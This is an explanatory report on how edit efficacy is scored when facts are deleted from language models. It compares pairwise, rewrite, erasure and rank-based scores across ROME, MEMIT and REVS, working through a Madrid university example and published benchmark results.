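# Edit efficacy as a test of whether a fact has been removed from a language model

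## What it means to edit or remove a fact

Edit efficacy is a score for whether a change to a language model had its intended effect on one fact. Language models learn many facts from their training text. Some go out of date, some were always wrong, and some concern people who want them removed. Retraining a large model to alter a single fact is too expensive, so researchers have developed model editing methods, which adjust a small part of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) so that the model answers differently about one subject. To measure efficacy, the most basic test of such a method, the researcher asks the model the edited question again, in the same words, and checks whether it now favors the intended answer. The score comes from work on inserting new facts. Researchers also report it when they try to delete old ones, but its meaning is much less clear in that case.

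### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the final steps. The network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

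$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

In one illustration with a four-word vocabulary, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

Picking a token from these probabilities is a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. The word with probability 0.33 in the illustration would never appear under greedy decoding, but would appear about one time in three under sampling. Sampling can be adjusted with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.1 raises the leading word's probability from 0.44 to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding,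 and a temperature above one flattens the distribution. Large models usually use some form of sampling because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

Many answers take more than one token. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model first computes probabilities for the next token and picks "Charles". It then adds "Charles" to the prompt and computes again, and "Darwin" is now the most probable token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of "Charles" multiplied by the probability of "Darwin" given "Charles". An evaluator can also score a long answer by teacher forcing, a practice from training in which the model always receives the correct preceding tokens instead of its own predictions. A model may then get credit for "Darwin" after a supplied "Charles" even if it would never have started its answer with "Charles".

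### Facts as triples, and two datasets of them

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. This report uses an example throughout from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, in which the subject is the Autonomous University of Madrid, the relation is "is located in", and the object is Spain. A prompt states the subject and relation, as in "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", for the model to complete with the object. The edit prompt is the exact wording given to the editing method.

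A triple states a fact in one direction only. Meng, Bau and colleagues found in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that a model stores "The Space Needle is Seattle's landmark" separately from "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An edit to the Madrid prompt may therefore leave the model's answer unchanged when someone asks it to list universities in Spain.

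The same researchers built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records for testing edits. Each record starts from a true fact and pairs it with a false object of the same kind. They chose false objects deliberately. A model gives these low probability beforehand, so an edit cannot score well merely by confirming what the model already tended to output. The appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* prints one record in full, about Gazi University, which has its headquarters in Ankara. The record contains:

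- the edit prompt, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", with the true object Ankara and the false object Glasgow;
- two paraphrase prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in";
- ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations that really are in Ankara, the Turkish Red Crescent among them;
- ten generation prompts, built from three openings with repeats, which call on the fact without asking for it ("The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including").

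The other common dataset, zsRE, is older. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, attached questions to relations so that a reading-comprehension system could extract facts from text. Editing researchers later reused the questions. A typical record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 entered service, the answer 1958, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question to check for side effects. The new answers in this original editing version are true, so zsRE tests whether a method can correct a model's facts, while CounterFact tests whether it can insert a false one.

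Neither CounterFact nor zsRE was designed for testing deletion. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) first had to exclude the facts their model did not know, since a model cannot lose a fact it never had. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, correctly answered only 34% of the CounterFact prompts and 25% of the zsRE prompts that have single-token answers. The final samples contained 587 and 454 facts, respectively. These public facts stand in for private ones and were chosen because a one-token answer is easy to check. The substitution may matter because the country of a well-known university probably appears in many training documents, while a private phone number probably appears in very few.

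### How ROME and MEMIT change the weights

The two editing methods that recur in this literature both work on the middle layers of a transformer, the type of network behind these models. Each layer contains a small feed-forward network, and Meng and colleagues treat that network's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. An input vector, the key, encodes the subject, and the matrix returns another vector, the value, which carries what the model associates with that subject. Their method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) first finds the key k\* by averaging the vectors that the last token of the subject's name produces after a variety of short random lead-ins. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict the new object, with a penalty for disturbing how the model completes "[subject] is a". Finally it replaces W at a single layer with

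$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

where C is a statistic of the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces and Λ is a vector proportional to the gap between v\* and the old value Wk\*. The new matrix returns exactly v\* for k\* while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J) and can write thousands of facts at once. In both methods the update controls what particular matrices return for particular keys, and nothing in the formula clears out other places where the model may hold the same fact.

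The logit lens is a tool for inspecting what those middle layers carry. It multiplies the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next, by the matrix that normally produces the final logits. This gives a probability distribution over words, as if the model had stopped at that layer. Patil and colleagues describe how applying the lens at each layer yields a series of distributions that gradually approaches the model's actual output.

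### Injection and deletion

Injecting a fact makes the model give a new answer, such as Sweden in place of Spain, while deleting a fact makes it stop giving, or lose, the old one. Hase and colleagues write the two as different optimization problems on the same prompt, where injection maximizes the probability of Sweden and deletion minimizes the probability of Spain. A tester can look for the specific answer that was injected. Deletion requires only that the old answer be absent, so it leaves open what the model should put after "which is located in" instead.

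In practice somebody usually has to choose. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, observe that editing algorithms redirect a prompt to a new target and do not take information out. Patil and colleagues compare three existing objectives for deletion:

- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the old answer, Spain, and leaves it to the model what comes up in its place.
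- Empty Response raises the probability of a string with no content. They tried "I don't know" and the bare word "dummy", and "dummy" worked better.
- Error Injection raises the probability of a false answer such as Sweden. They include it for comparison only, since in practice nobody wants a model to give wrong answers to sensitive questions.

Only Fact Erasure targets Spain directly. Empty Response and Error Injection reduce its probability indirectly, because softmax probabilities sum to 1. If "dummy" has probability 0.99 after the prompt, at most 0.01 remains for Spain. This limit applies only to the final output on that prompt, not to other prompts or to the layers in between.

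Hossain and Kagal tested further replacement answers on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. For a question about a popular book by the fictitious leadership writer Hsiao Yun-Hwa, they used the word "dummy", a made-up cookery title, and an "avoidant" reply that disclaims any knowledge of the author's books and offers *Pride and Prejudice* instead. The choice of answer made a large difference with ROME. After edits toward the cookery-style and avoidant answers, the model produced no output for some test questions. Part of the damage came from the number of edits, because they edited a tenth of the benchmark's questions at once and ROME is a method for editing single facts.

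The amount of information to be removed also varies. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses editing to remove the information a model stores about a whole subject, which requires coordinated changes to many related facts. Edit efficacy measures the much smaller task of deleting one triple.

### Three standards of removal

To delete a fact from a database, somebody finds its row, erases it, and can check that it is gone. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model's weights, by contrast, contain no separate entry for a fact that anyone could cleanly locate and delete. People therefore mean different things when they say a fact has been deleted from a model, and three standards cover most of these meanings.

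The least demanding standard is that the model does not state the fact when asked. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this "behavioral suppression" and warns that the knowledge may persist in the weights and come back under other prompts or decoding methods. Removal is stricter, because it leaves nothing in the model from which anyone could recover the fact. A filter that blocks the word "Spain" would achieve suppression without changing the model. For some purposes suppression is enough, and *SoK* (2025), another survey, presents it as the pragmatic option because full and irreversible erasure is so hard to guarantee.

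A stricter standard is that nobody can recover the fact. Testing this requires stating what access the attacker has and how many guesses count. Patil and colleagues treat a fact as incompletely deleted if the answer is among a small number B of candidates that an attacker extracts from the model, with B often set at 20. A short list of candidates is a breach if the attacker can try each one, as with a password, or act on all of them at once, for instance by emailing every possible address. The person whose data it is would also be unlikely to accept their real address appearing in a list of twenty. If an attack fails, a different one might still recover the fact.

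Someone can recover a deleted fact without any technical attack. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes facts that a model no longer recalls directly but can still infer from related ones. In the running example, the university's name contains the word Madrid, so a model that still has the triple (Madrid, is located in, Spain) can work out the deleted answer in one step. Blocking that inference would require damaging knowledge that nobody asked to remove.

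The most demanding standard requires the model to be as if it had never learned the fact. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this standard. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Training involves chance, so a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and unlearning is exact if the altered model has the same distribution as one trained from scratch on D without F. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between the two distributions, in weights or in behaviour, stay below a tolerance τ. They class knowledge editing separately because it overwrites a behaviour and leaves the influence of the data in place. Their definition also concerns a set of documents, while a triple states a proposition that any number of documents may contain or imply.

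The ranking by strength is not perfectly strict, because a model that never learned a fact may still state it. For example, a model trained on no pages about the Autonomous University of Madrid might still complete the prompt with "Spain" from the name alone. It would meet the never-learned standard but fail the simpler test of not stating the fact. Researchers disagree about which standard a deletion should meet, and it is a separate question which of them, if any, a model with high edit efficacy meets.

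## How edit efficacy is computed for a single fact

For every version of edit efficacy, the evaluator gives the edited model the edit prompt and records the probability or rank of one or two particular answers. The versions differ in which answers the evaluator looks at and what counts as success, so the same edit can pass under one version and fail under another.

Some invented numbers for the Madrid example will show this. Before any edit, the model completes "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with Spain at a probability of 0.80 and Sweden at 0.01. Suppose three people each try to get rid of Spain in a different way:

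- Edit A pushes the model toward Sweden, which rises to 0.30. Spain falls to 0.25 and is now the second most probable token.
- Edit B flattens the whole distribution. Spain drops to 0.04 but is still first, because no other token has more. Sweden stays at 0.01.
- Edit C makes the model give the empty response "dummy", which reaches 0.99. Spain has 0.001 and is in third place, and Sweden has 0.0005.

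In the formulas below, p(x) is the model's probability of answer x given the edit prompt before the edit, and p′(x) is that probability after the edit. The old answer is o and the new answer is o\*.

### Top-1 accuracy and pairwise success

The oldest version is top-1 accuracy, which early editing papers used on zsRE. An edit passes if the new answer is the model's most probable output:

$$\text{top-1} = \mathbb{1}\left[\,o^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\, p'(x)\,\right]$$

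The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* kept this version for its zsRE test, which used 10,000 records and GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The unedited model already scored 22.2%, because the new answers in zsRE are true and a model may give some of them before any edit. ROME raised the score to 99.8%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact reached 99.6%, so the test did little to distinguish ROME from this cruder method.

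On CounterFact, where the false objects start with low probability, the same researchers scored edits by comparing the new answer with the old one:

$$\text{pairwise success} = \mathbb{1}\left[\,p'(o^{*}) > p'(o)\,\right] \qquad\qquad \text{magnitude} = p'(o^{*}) - p'(o)$$

The Efficacy Score is the share of facts that pass, and the Efficacy Magnitude is the average difference between the probabilities of the new answer and the original one. Neither formula includes any other answer. If an edit meant to replace Spain with Sweden left Sweden at 0.02, Spain at 0.01 and Norway at 0.90, it would pass, although the model would almost never answer Sweden.

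Some facts pass the test before any edit. GPT-2 XL preferred the false object to the true one in 22.2% of CounterFact cases, and GPT-J did in 16.3%. After ROME edits, the pass rates were 100.0% and 99.9%. Most competing methods also passed on nearly all facts, so they differ mainly in the size of the margin. MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to compute the weight changes, passed on 97.4% of facts in GPT-J, but its average margin was 71.5 percentage points, compared with 99.4 for ROME. KE, an older method of the same type, passed on 84.3% of facts in GPT-2 XL, with an average margin of 33.9 points.

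In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues kept pairwise success for CounterFact and top-1 accuracy for zsRE, but wrote that a fact that passes the pairwise test is edited only "at a superficial level". Their results on 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J support this. MEMIT raised pairwise success from 15.2% to 98.9%. A fine-tuning baseline scored highest, at 99.4%, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write normal text, and its score for varied, non-repetitive wording fell from 622 to 294. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 50.2%, and its scores on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects were also within half a point of 50%, about what choosing at random between the two answers would give.

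Pairwise success still appears to be in use. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an "Efficacy Score" on CounterFact for runs of 10,000 edits and more. The pairwise test was introduced under that name and on that dataset. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter criterion for facts that ought to change along with the edited one, counting such a fact as updated only if the model's answer is exactly the new object. Five editing methods averaged 62.5% on that measure with GPT-J.

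In the example, Edit A passes both tests because Sweden, at 0.30, is more probable than Spain and everything else. Edit A's magnitude is only 0.05. Edits B and C fail the pairwise test because Spain is still more probable than Sweden. Edit C fails by 0.0005, when both countries have almost no chance of appearing. It passes top-1 accuracy if the evaluator enters "dummy" as the new answer, but fails if the evaluator enters Sweden.

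### The rewrite score and the erasure score

Hase and colleagues replaced the comparison of two answers with the change in one. Their rewrite score is the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p'(o^{*}) - p(o^{*})}{1 - p(o^{*})}$$

They gave two reasons for the change. They were studying several kinds of edit, including ones that strengthen or erase the old answer, and the difference between two answers' probabilities does not suit all of them. They also wanted a scale from 0 to 1 that would make different facts comparable. Edit A raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.01 to 0.30 and scores 0.29/0.99, or 0.29. Edit B leaves that probability unchanged and scores 0. Edit C scores slightly below zero, because the formula goes negative whenever an edit lowers the probability it was supposed to raise.

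For deletion the target is the old answer and the desired probability is 0 instead of 1. Both cases fit one general form, in which L is the value that the edit aims for and x is the answer it targets:

$$\frac{p'(x) - p(x)}{L - p(x)}$$

Setting L = 1 gives the rewrite score. Setting L = 0 and x = o gives the erasure score, which Patil and colleagues write out as

$$\text{erasure score} = 1 - \frac{p'(o)}{p(o)}$$

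This is the share of the old answer's probability that the edit removed. Edit A scores 1 − 0.25/0.80, or 0.69. Edit B scores 0.95 and Edit C scores 0.999. This is the only version so far whose value depends on the old answer alone, so it is the natural choice for a claim of deletion. A high score can still be misleading. After Edit B, Spain has a probability of 0.04 but everything else is lower, so greedy decoding answers "Spain" every time, as it did before the edit.

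Hase and colleagues used this version in an experiment on what they call Fact Erasure, to test whether a fact is easier to erase at the layers that seem to hold it. They located each fact in GPT-J with causal tracing, which scrambles the subject's name with random noise, then restores the hidden states of a few layers and measures how much of the old answer's probability returns. They then erased the facts at different layers with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and two forms of constrained fine-tuning. The choice of layer alone explained 86% of the variation in scores with ROME and 93% with MEMIT. Adding the tracing result for that layer raised the explained variation by at most 0.3 percentage points for any method. They suggest that a change at one layer can override information that other layers supply. If so, a high erasure score is no evidence that the edit changed the place where the model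 stores the fact.

The two formulas are easy to confuse because papers can report both under one name. Patil and colleagues report a single "Rewrite Score" for every deletion objective, and use the erasure formula when the objective lowers a probability. For ROME on CounterFact, they report 99.69% for Fact Erasure and 99.58% for Empty Response. The first figure means that the old answers lost 99.69% of their probability on average. The second means that the word "dummy" gained 99.58% of the probability it could have gained, and does not measure the old answers. With MEMIT on zsRE, both objectives score 91.34%, but the Fact Erasure score measures the old answers' loss of probability and the Empty Response score measures the gain for "dummy".

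An Empty Response score puts an upper limit on the old answer's probability but doesn't measure that probability. Edit C scores 0.99 on "dummy", and it would score the same if the probability of "Spain" were 0.009 instead of 0.001. The limit can also be high. MEMIT with Empty Response averaged 87.54% on CounterFact, which leaves about 12% of the probability for all other words, and the old answer could have most of that or almost none. The score can also be low even when the old answer is very unlikely. If an edit toward "dummy" made the model answer "unknown" nearly every time, "Spain" would be just as unlikely, but the score would be close to zero.

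### The rank of the old answer

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, measure the old answer's position in the list of candidates instead of its probability. REVS is both an editing method and the source of a new efficacy formula, and the abbreviation stands for Rank Editing in the Vocabulary Space. They argue that it is not enough to knock a sensitive token off the top of the list, because someone who draws repeatedly from the most probable tokens may still get it. Let r be the token's rank after the edit, where rank 1 is the most probable. Then

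$$\text{Score@}k = \begin{cases} r/k & \text{if } r < k \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, k is 100, so a token gets the maximum score only when at least 99 others rank above it. Spain scores 0.01 before the edit, 0.02 after Edit A, 0.01 after Edit B and 0.03 after Edit C. (The published results give unedited models a score of 0.00, where the formula gives 0.01. Counting ranks from zero would account for the difference.) By this measure, none of the three edits is very effective.

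A rank does not show how far apart the candidates' probabilities are. Spain has a one in four chance of appearing under Edit A and a one in a thousand chance under Edit C, yet the scores differ by only 0.01. Edit C is much better if the concern is what ordinary users will see, and the rank score does not reflect this. The low scores are fair, however, for an attacker who can read the model's list of candidates and try each in turn, because Spain is the second or third guess under both edits.

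### Disagreement over the same edit

The table collects the results for the example. The first three scores treat Sweden as the new answer throughout.

| | Before | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Spain | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Probability of Sweden | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Top-1 accuracy | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Pairwise success (magnitude) | fail (−0.79) | pass (+0.05) | fail (−0.03) | fail (−0.0005) |
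| Rewrite score | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Erasure score | 0 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Score@100 for Spain | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Pairwise success ranks the edits almost backwards when the goal is to delete Spain. Edit A passes, although the model still answers Spain a quarter of the time under sampling, and Edit C fails, although it removes all but a thousandth of Spain's probability. This happens because pairwise success compares Spain with Sweden, which is irrelevant when the edit isn't meant to produce a specific new answer.

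Simple arithmetic shows what each score guarantees about Spain on the edit prompt:

- A pairwise pass guarantees only that Spain is below 0.5, because Sweden must have more and the two cannot exceed 1 together. A failure guarantees nothing, since both could be tiny.
- A rewrite score of R leaves Spain with at most (1 − R) times 1 − p(o\*). For Edit A this limit is 0.70, far above the true value of 0.25. At a score of 0.99 the limit is about 0.01.
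- An erasure score of E fixes Spain's probability exactly, at (1 − E) times its value before the edit, but does not fix its rank.
- A rank of r limits Spain to at most 1/r, because r tokens have at least that much each. A full Score@100 therefore means a probability of no more than 0.01.

Readers cannot convert one score into another without the underlying numbers. For example, they cannot compute the erasure score or Score@k from a pass rate alone, but they could compute both if a paper gave the old answer's probability and rank before and after the edit.

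### Answers of more than one token

The formulas above treat the answer as a single token. Names, addresses and numbers usually take several tokens, so an evaluator has to decide how to combine them.

Multiplying the tokens' probabilities tends to give longer answers lower values, which can decide the result of a pairwise test. Suppose the new answer is New Zealand, with a probability of 0.30 for "New" and 0.95 for "Zealand" after "New". The product is 0.285, which is below Spain's 0.40, so the edit fails. Some evaluators might correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which for two tokens is the square root of the product. That gives 0.53, so the edit passes even though the model hasn't changed.

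The product causes a different problem for deletion. Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.90 and "Darwin" a probability of 0.99 after "Charles", and an edit lowers the first probability to 0.009 without changing the second. The probability of the full name falls by 99%, and the erasure score is 0.99. But anyone who types "Charles" at the end of the prompt will still get "Darwin" almost every time, which teacher forcing would reveal.

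Ashuach and colleagues handle long answers by choosing a small set T of tokens to suppress and taking the best score among them:

$$\text{Efficacy@}k = \max_{t \in T}\ \text{Score@}k(t)$$

In the experiments, T contains two tokens. The method selects the rarest ones, using a token's number in the model's vocabulary as a rough guide to rarity, and leaves out common parts such as e-mail domains. The made-up address lewis.david@email.com splits into "le", "wis", ".d", "avid", "@email" and ".com", and the method targets "wis" and "avid". If "wis" ended up at rank 60 and "avid" at rank 5, their scores would be 0.60 and 0.05, and the efficacy would be 0.60.

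Taking the maximum makes sense because an attacker needs the complete address, so the difficulty of the whole task depends on the hardest token to recover. An average would give a method a worse score for leaving easy tokens in place, even when one missing token makes the address useless.

The argument is sound only if the attacker has no other way to fill the gap. The method's illustration uses the prompt "Contact David Lewis at", and an attacker who recovered every token of the address except "wis" could complete it from the name in the prompt. Similarly, in one real output after editing, the model no longer produces an editor's exact address but still gives the correct domain, first initial and start of the surname. The maximum suits arbitrary strings such as identity numbers much better than addresses made from people's names.

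The choice of tokens also strongly affects the result. On e-mail addresses in GPT-J, REVS reached 96.1% efficacy when it targeted the rarest tokens, 86.8% with the first tokens and 67.7% with the most frequent. An efficacy figure for a long answer therefore means little unless the paper states which tokens it covers.

### Facts the model knew before the edit

Including facts that the model never knew distorts every version of the score. Some of them pass a pairwise test before any edit, as the 16.3% for unedited GPT-J shows. The erasure score becomes unstable because it divides by the starting probability. If Spain began at 0.0004 and ended at 0.0002, the score would be 0.5, although the change is too small to matter.

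Hase and colleagues kept a fact only if the correct object appeared within the first 36 tokens that GPT-J generated by greedy decoding. About a third of the CounterFact prompts met this condition, which left 652 facts from the tenth of the dataset they used. For the erasure experiment, they also required the correct object to have a probability of at least 0.02 directly after the prompt, which reduced the sample to 489.

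The second filter removed a quarter of the facts that GPT-J had just stated correctly somewhere in its text, because the model gave the correct answer less than a 2% chance of coming immediately after the prompt. It may, for example, have begun with "the" or the name of a city before reaching the country. An efficacy score based on the next token would start close to zero for such a fact, even if the model could state it a few words later. The filter avoids this problem, but only by excluding the facts for which the score would be a poor guide.

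Models can reproduce far fewer items of private information before editing. Ashuach and colleagues used software that detects personal data to search 15,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The passages came from a set known to contain text that another model had memorised. The researchers then gave Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the text before each item and checked whether it reproduced the item exactly. It reproduced 205 of 1,631 e-mail addresses, none of the 357 phone numbers and none of the 55 IP addresses. An evaluator who tested only whether the model still produces each e-mail address could have reported 87% of them as deleted without making any edit.

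### REVS on Llama-3-8B

Ashuach and colleagues tested their method and six others on three datasets. The first two are the 205 e-mail addresses and the 203 long web addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorised during its original training. For the third, a synthetic dataset, they used Claude 3 Sonnet, another language model, to write 200 sentences of the kind found in medical, tax and employment records. They then inserted invented US social security numbers and trained Llama-3-8B until it had memorised them.

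REVS edits neurons in the feed-forward layers, where a neuron here means a column of a layer's second weight matrix. For each target token, it finds the layers where the token ranks high under the logit lens. Within those layers, it picks neurons that respond strongly to the prompt and promote the token, and it changes them until the token's rank is low enough. On the social security data, it could change up to 130 neurons per layer.

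The competing methods included constrained fine-tuning, which lowers the target's probability while limiting the size of the weight changes, and a version of MEMIT that lowers the old answer's probability instead of raising a new one's. MEMIT normally needs a subject, but many sentences with an e-mail address have none, so the researchers used the last characters of the prompt instead. Max-Entropy and Head Projection, two further objectives from Patil and colleagues, also act on the middle layers. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations on the target, and NPO-KL trains the model away from the target while keeping its other outputs steady.

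Each method had to delete all its targets before the evaluation, in batches of 50 for e-mail and web addresses. The table gives percentages averaged over six random splits, with k = 100. Generalization is Efficacy@100 on four other prompts that lead to the same social security number. Specificity is the share of memorised items outside the deletion request that the model still reproduces exactly.

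| Method | Social security: efficacy | generalization | specificity | E-mail: efficacy | specificity | Web: efficacy | specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 98.9 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 30.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 63.9 | 50.4 | 24.3 | 53.0 | 49.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| MEMIT | 30.7 | 23.9 | 22.7 | 63.6 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 12.0 |
| Max-Entropy | 5.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 69.8 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 8.1 |
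| Head Projection | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 64.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 | 7.3 |
| RMU | 13.5 | 16.7 | 38.7 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 12.2 | 41.8 |
| NPO-KL | 38.8 | 36.1 | 6.3 | 24.3 | 51.0 | 11.0 | 50.9 |

REVS is clearly the best method on the social security numbers. On e-mail addresses, three methods have higher efficacy than REVS, led by Max-Entropy with 69.8%. But Max-Entropy also destroyed about 80% of the addresses it was supposed to leave alone, compared with 34% for REVS, so ranking the methods by efficacy alone would put the wrong one first. On web addresses, REVS reached 78.2% efficacy, but even it lost more than two thirds of the unrelated addresses.

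The comparison somewhat favors REVS, because REVS lowers ranks and the score measures ranks, whereas most of the other methods work on probabilities or activations. This doesn't fully explain REVS's higher score, because the researchers gave Head Projection an objective that pushes the target out of the top 100, and it still scored only 3.1% on the social security numbers. They also tuned every method for the best combined score, so a method with low efficacy here might score higher if side effects were ignored.

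Efficacy scores also don't carry over from one model to another. REVS reached 97.2% on e-mail addresses with GPT-J but 59.7% with Llama-3-8B. MEMIT reached 98.5% on the social security numbers with GPT-J but 30.7% with Llama-3-8B. Each score applies to a particular combination of method, model and set of facts, so a vendor who quotes a score from a different model has given very little evidence about the model in question.

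### A high average and a single fact

Researchers compute efficacy for each fact but almost always publish an average. The average is the right figure for comparing methods, but someone who has asked for one fact to be removed can infer little about that fact from it.

When each edit is scored as pass or fail, MEMIT's 98.9% on 10,000 edits means that about 110 edits failed, but the average does not identify them. The paper's margin of error of 0.2 percentage points describes how precisely the researchers know that average, not how close each edit came to success.

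With a continuous score, very different outcomes can produce the same average. ROME with Fact Erasure averaged 99.69% over 587 facts. The total shortfall from a perfect result is 0.31% of 587, equivalent to about 1.8 facts keeping all their original probability. Every fact might have kept 0.31% of its original probability, 18 facts might each have kept a tenth, or one fact might have survived intact while the others lost nearly everything. The first outcome would satisfy most people, but the last would be a complete failure for whoever the surviving fact concerns.

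Averages of ranks are even harder to interpret. The 59.7% for REVS on e-mail addresses could mean that the better-hidden target token of every address was near rank 60, or that about 60% of the addresses had a token outside the top 100 while the rest were almost unchanged. It does not mean that REVS deleted 59.7% of the addresses.

Rewrite scores also cluster around 99% partly because experimenters chose that limit. Hase and colleagues tuned their editing methods on 100 CounterFact facts so that the average rewrite score did not exceed 99%, because pushing it higher was easy but risked worse results on reworded prompts and neighbouring facts.

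Later edits to a model can also make the score for one fact out of date. Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in 20 rounds of 100, and measured efficacy after every round. Efficacy held steady at first, fell quickly after the tenth round and had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. Anyone who relies on a per-fact score therefore needs to measure it on the model in use, after the last edit.

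## How paraphrase and neighbourhood tests differ from efficacy

Edit efficacy covers one subject in one wording. Researchers usually report two other tests with it. A paraphrase test keeps the subject and rewords the question to measure rephrase robustness, which many papers call generalization. A neighbourhood test keeps the relation and changes the subject to measure neighbourhood retention, which many papers call specificity or locality.

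A small test set for the Madrid example could contain five prompts:

- the edit prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in";
- two rephrasings, "Autonomous University of Madrid is situated in" and "The country that is home to the Autonomous University of Madrid is";
- two neighbourhood prompts, "University of Salamanca, which is located in" and "Seville Cathedral is situated in".

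A good deletion makes Spain improbable after all three prompts about the Autonomous University but leaves Spain's probability unchanged for Salamanca and Seville, because those facts were not meant to be removed. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses neighbours with the same true answer because the model probably represents them similarly, so an edit is more likely to spill over onto them than onto random subjects. The zsRE dataset uses a random unrelated fact instead, and its specificity score hardly varies. On GPT-2 XL, the score was between 23.2% and 24.9% for all seven editors compared, and 24.2% for the unedited model.

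### The two scores and their harmonic mean

As before, p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the edit, now written p(x | q) because the prompt q varies. Let R be the rephrasings of one fact and N its neighbourhood prompts. The pairwise forms are

$$\text{paraphrase} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{q \in R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,p'(o^{*} \mid q) > p'(o \mid q)\,\right] \qquad \text{neighbourhood} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{q \in N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,p'(o \mid q) > p'(o^{*} \mid q)\,\right]$$

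The inequality is reversed for the neighbours because Spain remains the correct answer for them. *MetaKE* (2026) still evaluates CounterFact edits by comparing the two answers.

Hase and colleagues normalise both scores, as they do for efficacy. Their paraphrase score is the rewrite score computed on each rephrasing and averaged. For a neighbourhood prompt q the score is

$$1 - \frac{\left|\,p'(o^{*} \mid q) - p(o^{*} \mid q)\,\right|}{0.5 + \left|\,p(o^{*} \mid q) - 0.5\,\right|}$$

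The denominator is the furthest the new answer's probability could have moved in either direction, so 1 means no change and 0 means the largest possible change. For deletion, the paraphrase score is the erasure score computed on each rephrasing. The neighbourhood formula stays the same, so it still measures the change in the probability of "Sweden", even when the edit was meant to erase "Spain".

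To rank methods by one number, Meng and colleagues combine efficacy (E), paraphrase (P) and neighbourhood (N) scores in a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{N}}$$

A harmonic mean falls steeply when any one component is low. On CounterFact, plain fine-tuning of GPT-J scores 100.0% for efficacy, 96.6% for paraphrase and 10.3% for neighbourhood. The ordinary average of these scores is 69.0%, but their harmonic mean is 25.5%, little better than the unedited model's 23.6%. Hase and colleagues use the ordinary average for their overall score, so overall scores from different papers may not be comparable.

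### Patterns of passing and failing

The table applies the tests to the deletion of Spain. It assumes that the evaluator measures the probability of Spain on every prompt. A pass means that Spain has become improbable for the Autonomous University and that its probability is unchanged for the neighbours. The last column gives the closest match among edits that inject a new answer into GPT-J, with pairwise scores from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* in the order efficacy, paraphrase, neighbourhood.

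| Edit prompt | Rephrasings | Neighbours | Likely diagnosis | Similar result for injection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | fail | pass | The edit is tied to one wording | Constrained fine-tuning: 99.6, 47.9, 78.6 |
| pass | pass | fail | The edit bans the word "Spain" everywhere, or has damaged the model | Plain fine-tuning: 100.0, 96.6, 10.3 |
| pass | fail | fail | The edit misses rewordings and also hits other subjects | MEND: 97.4, 53.6, 53.9 |
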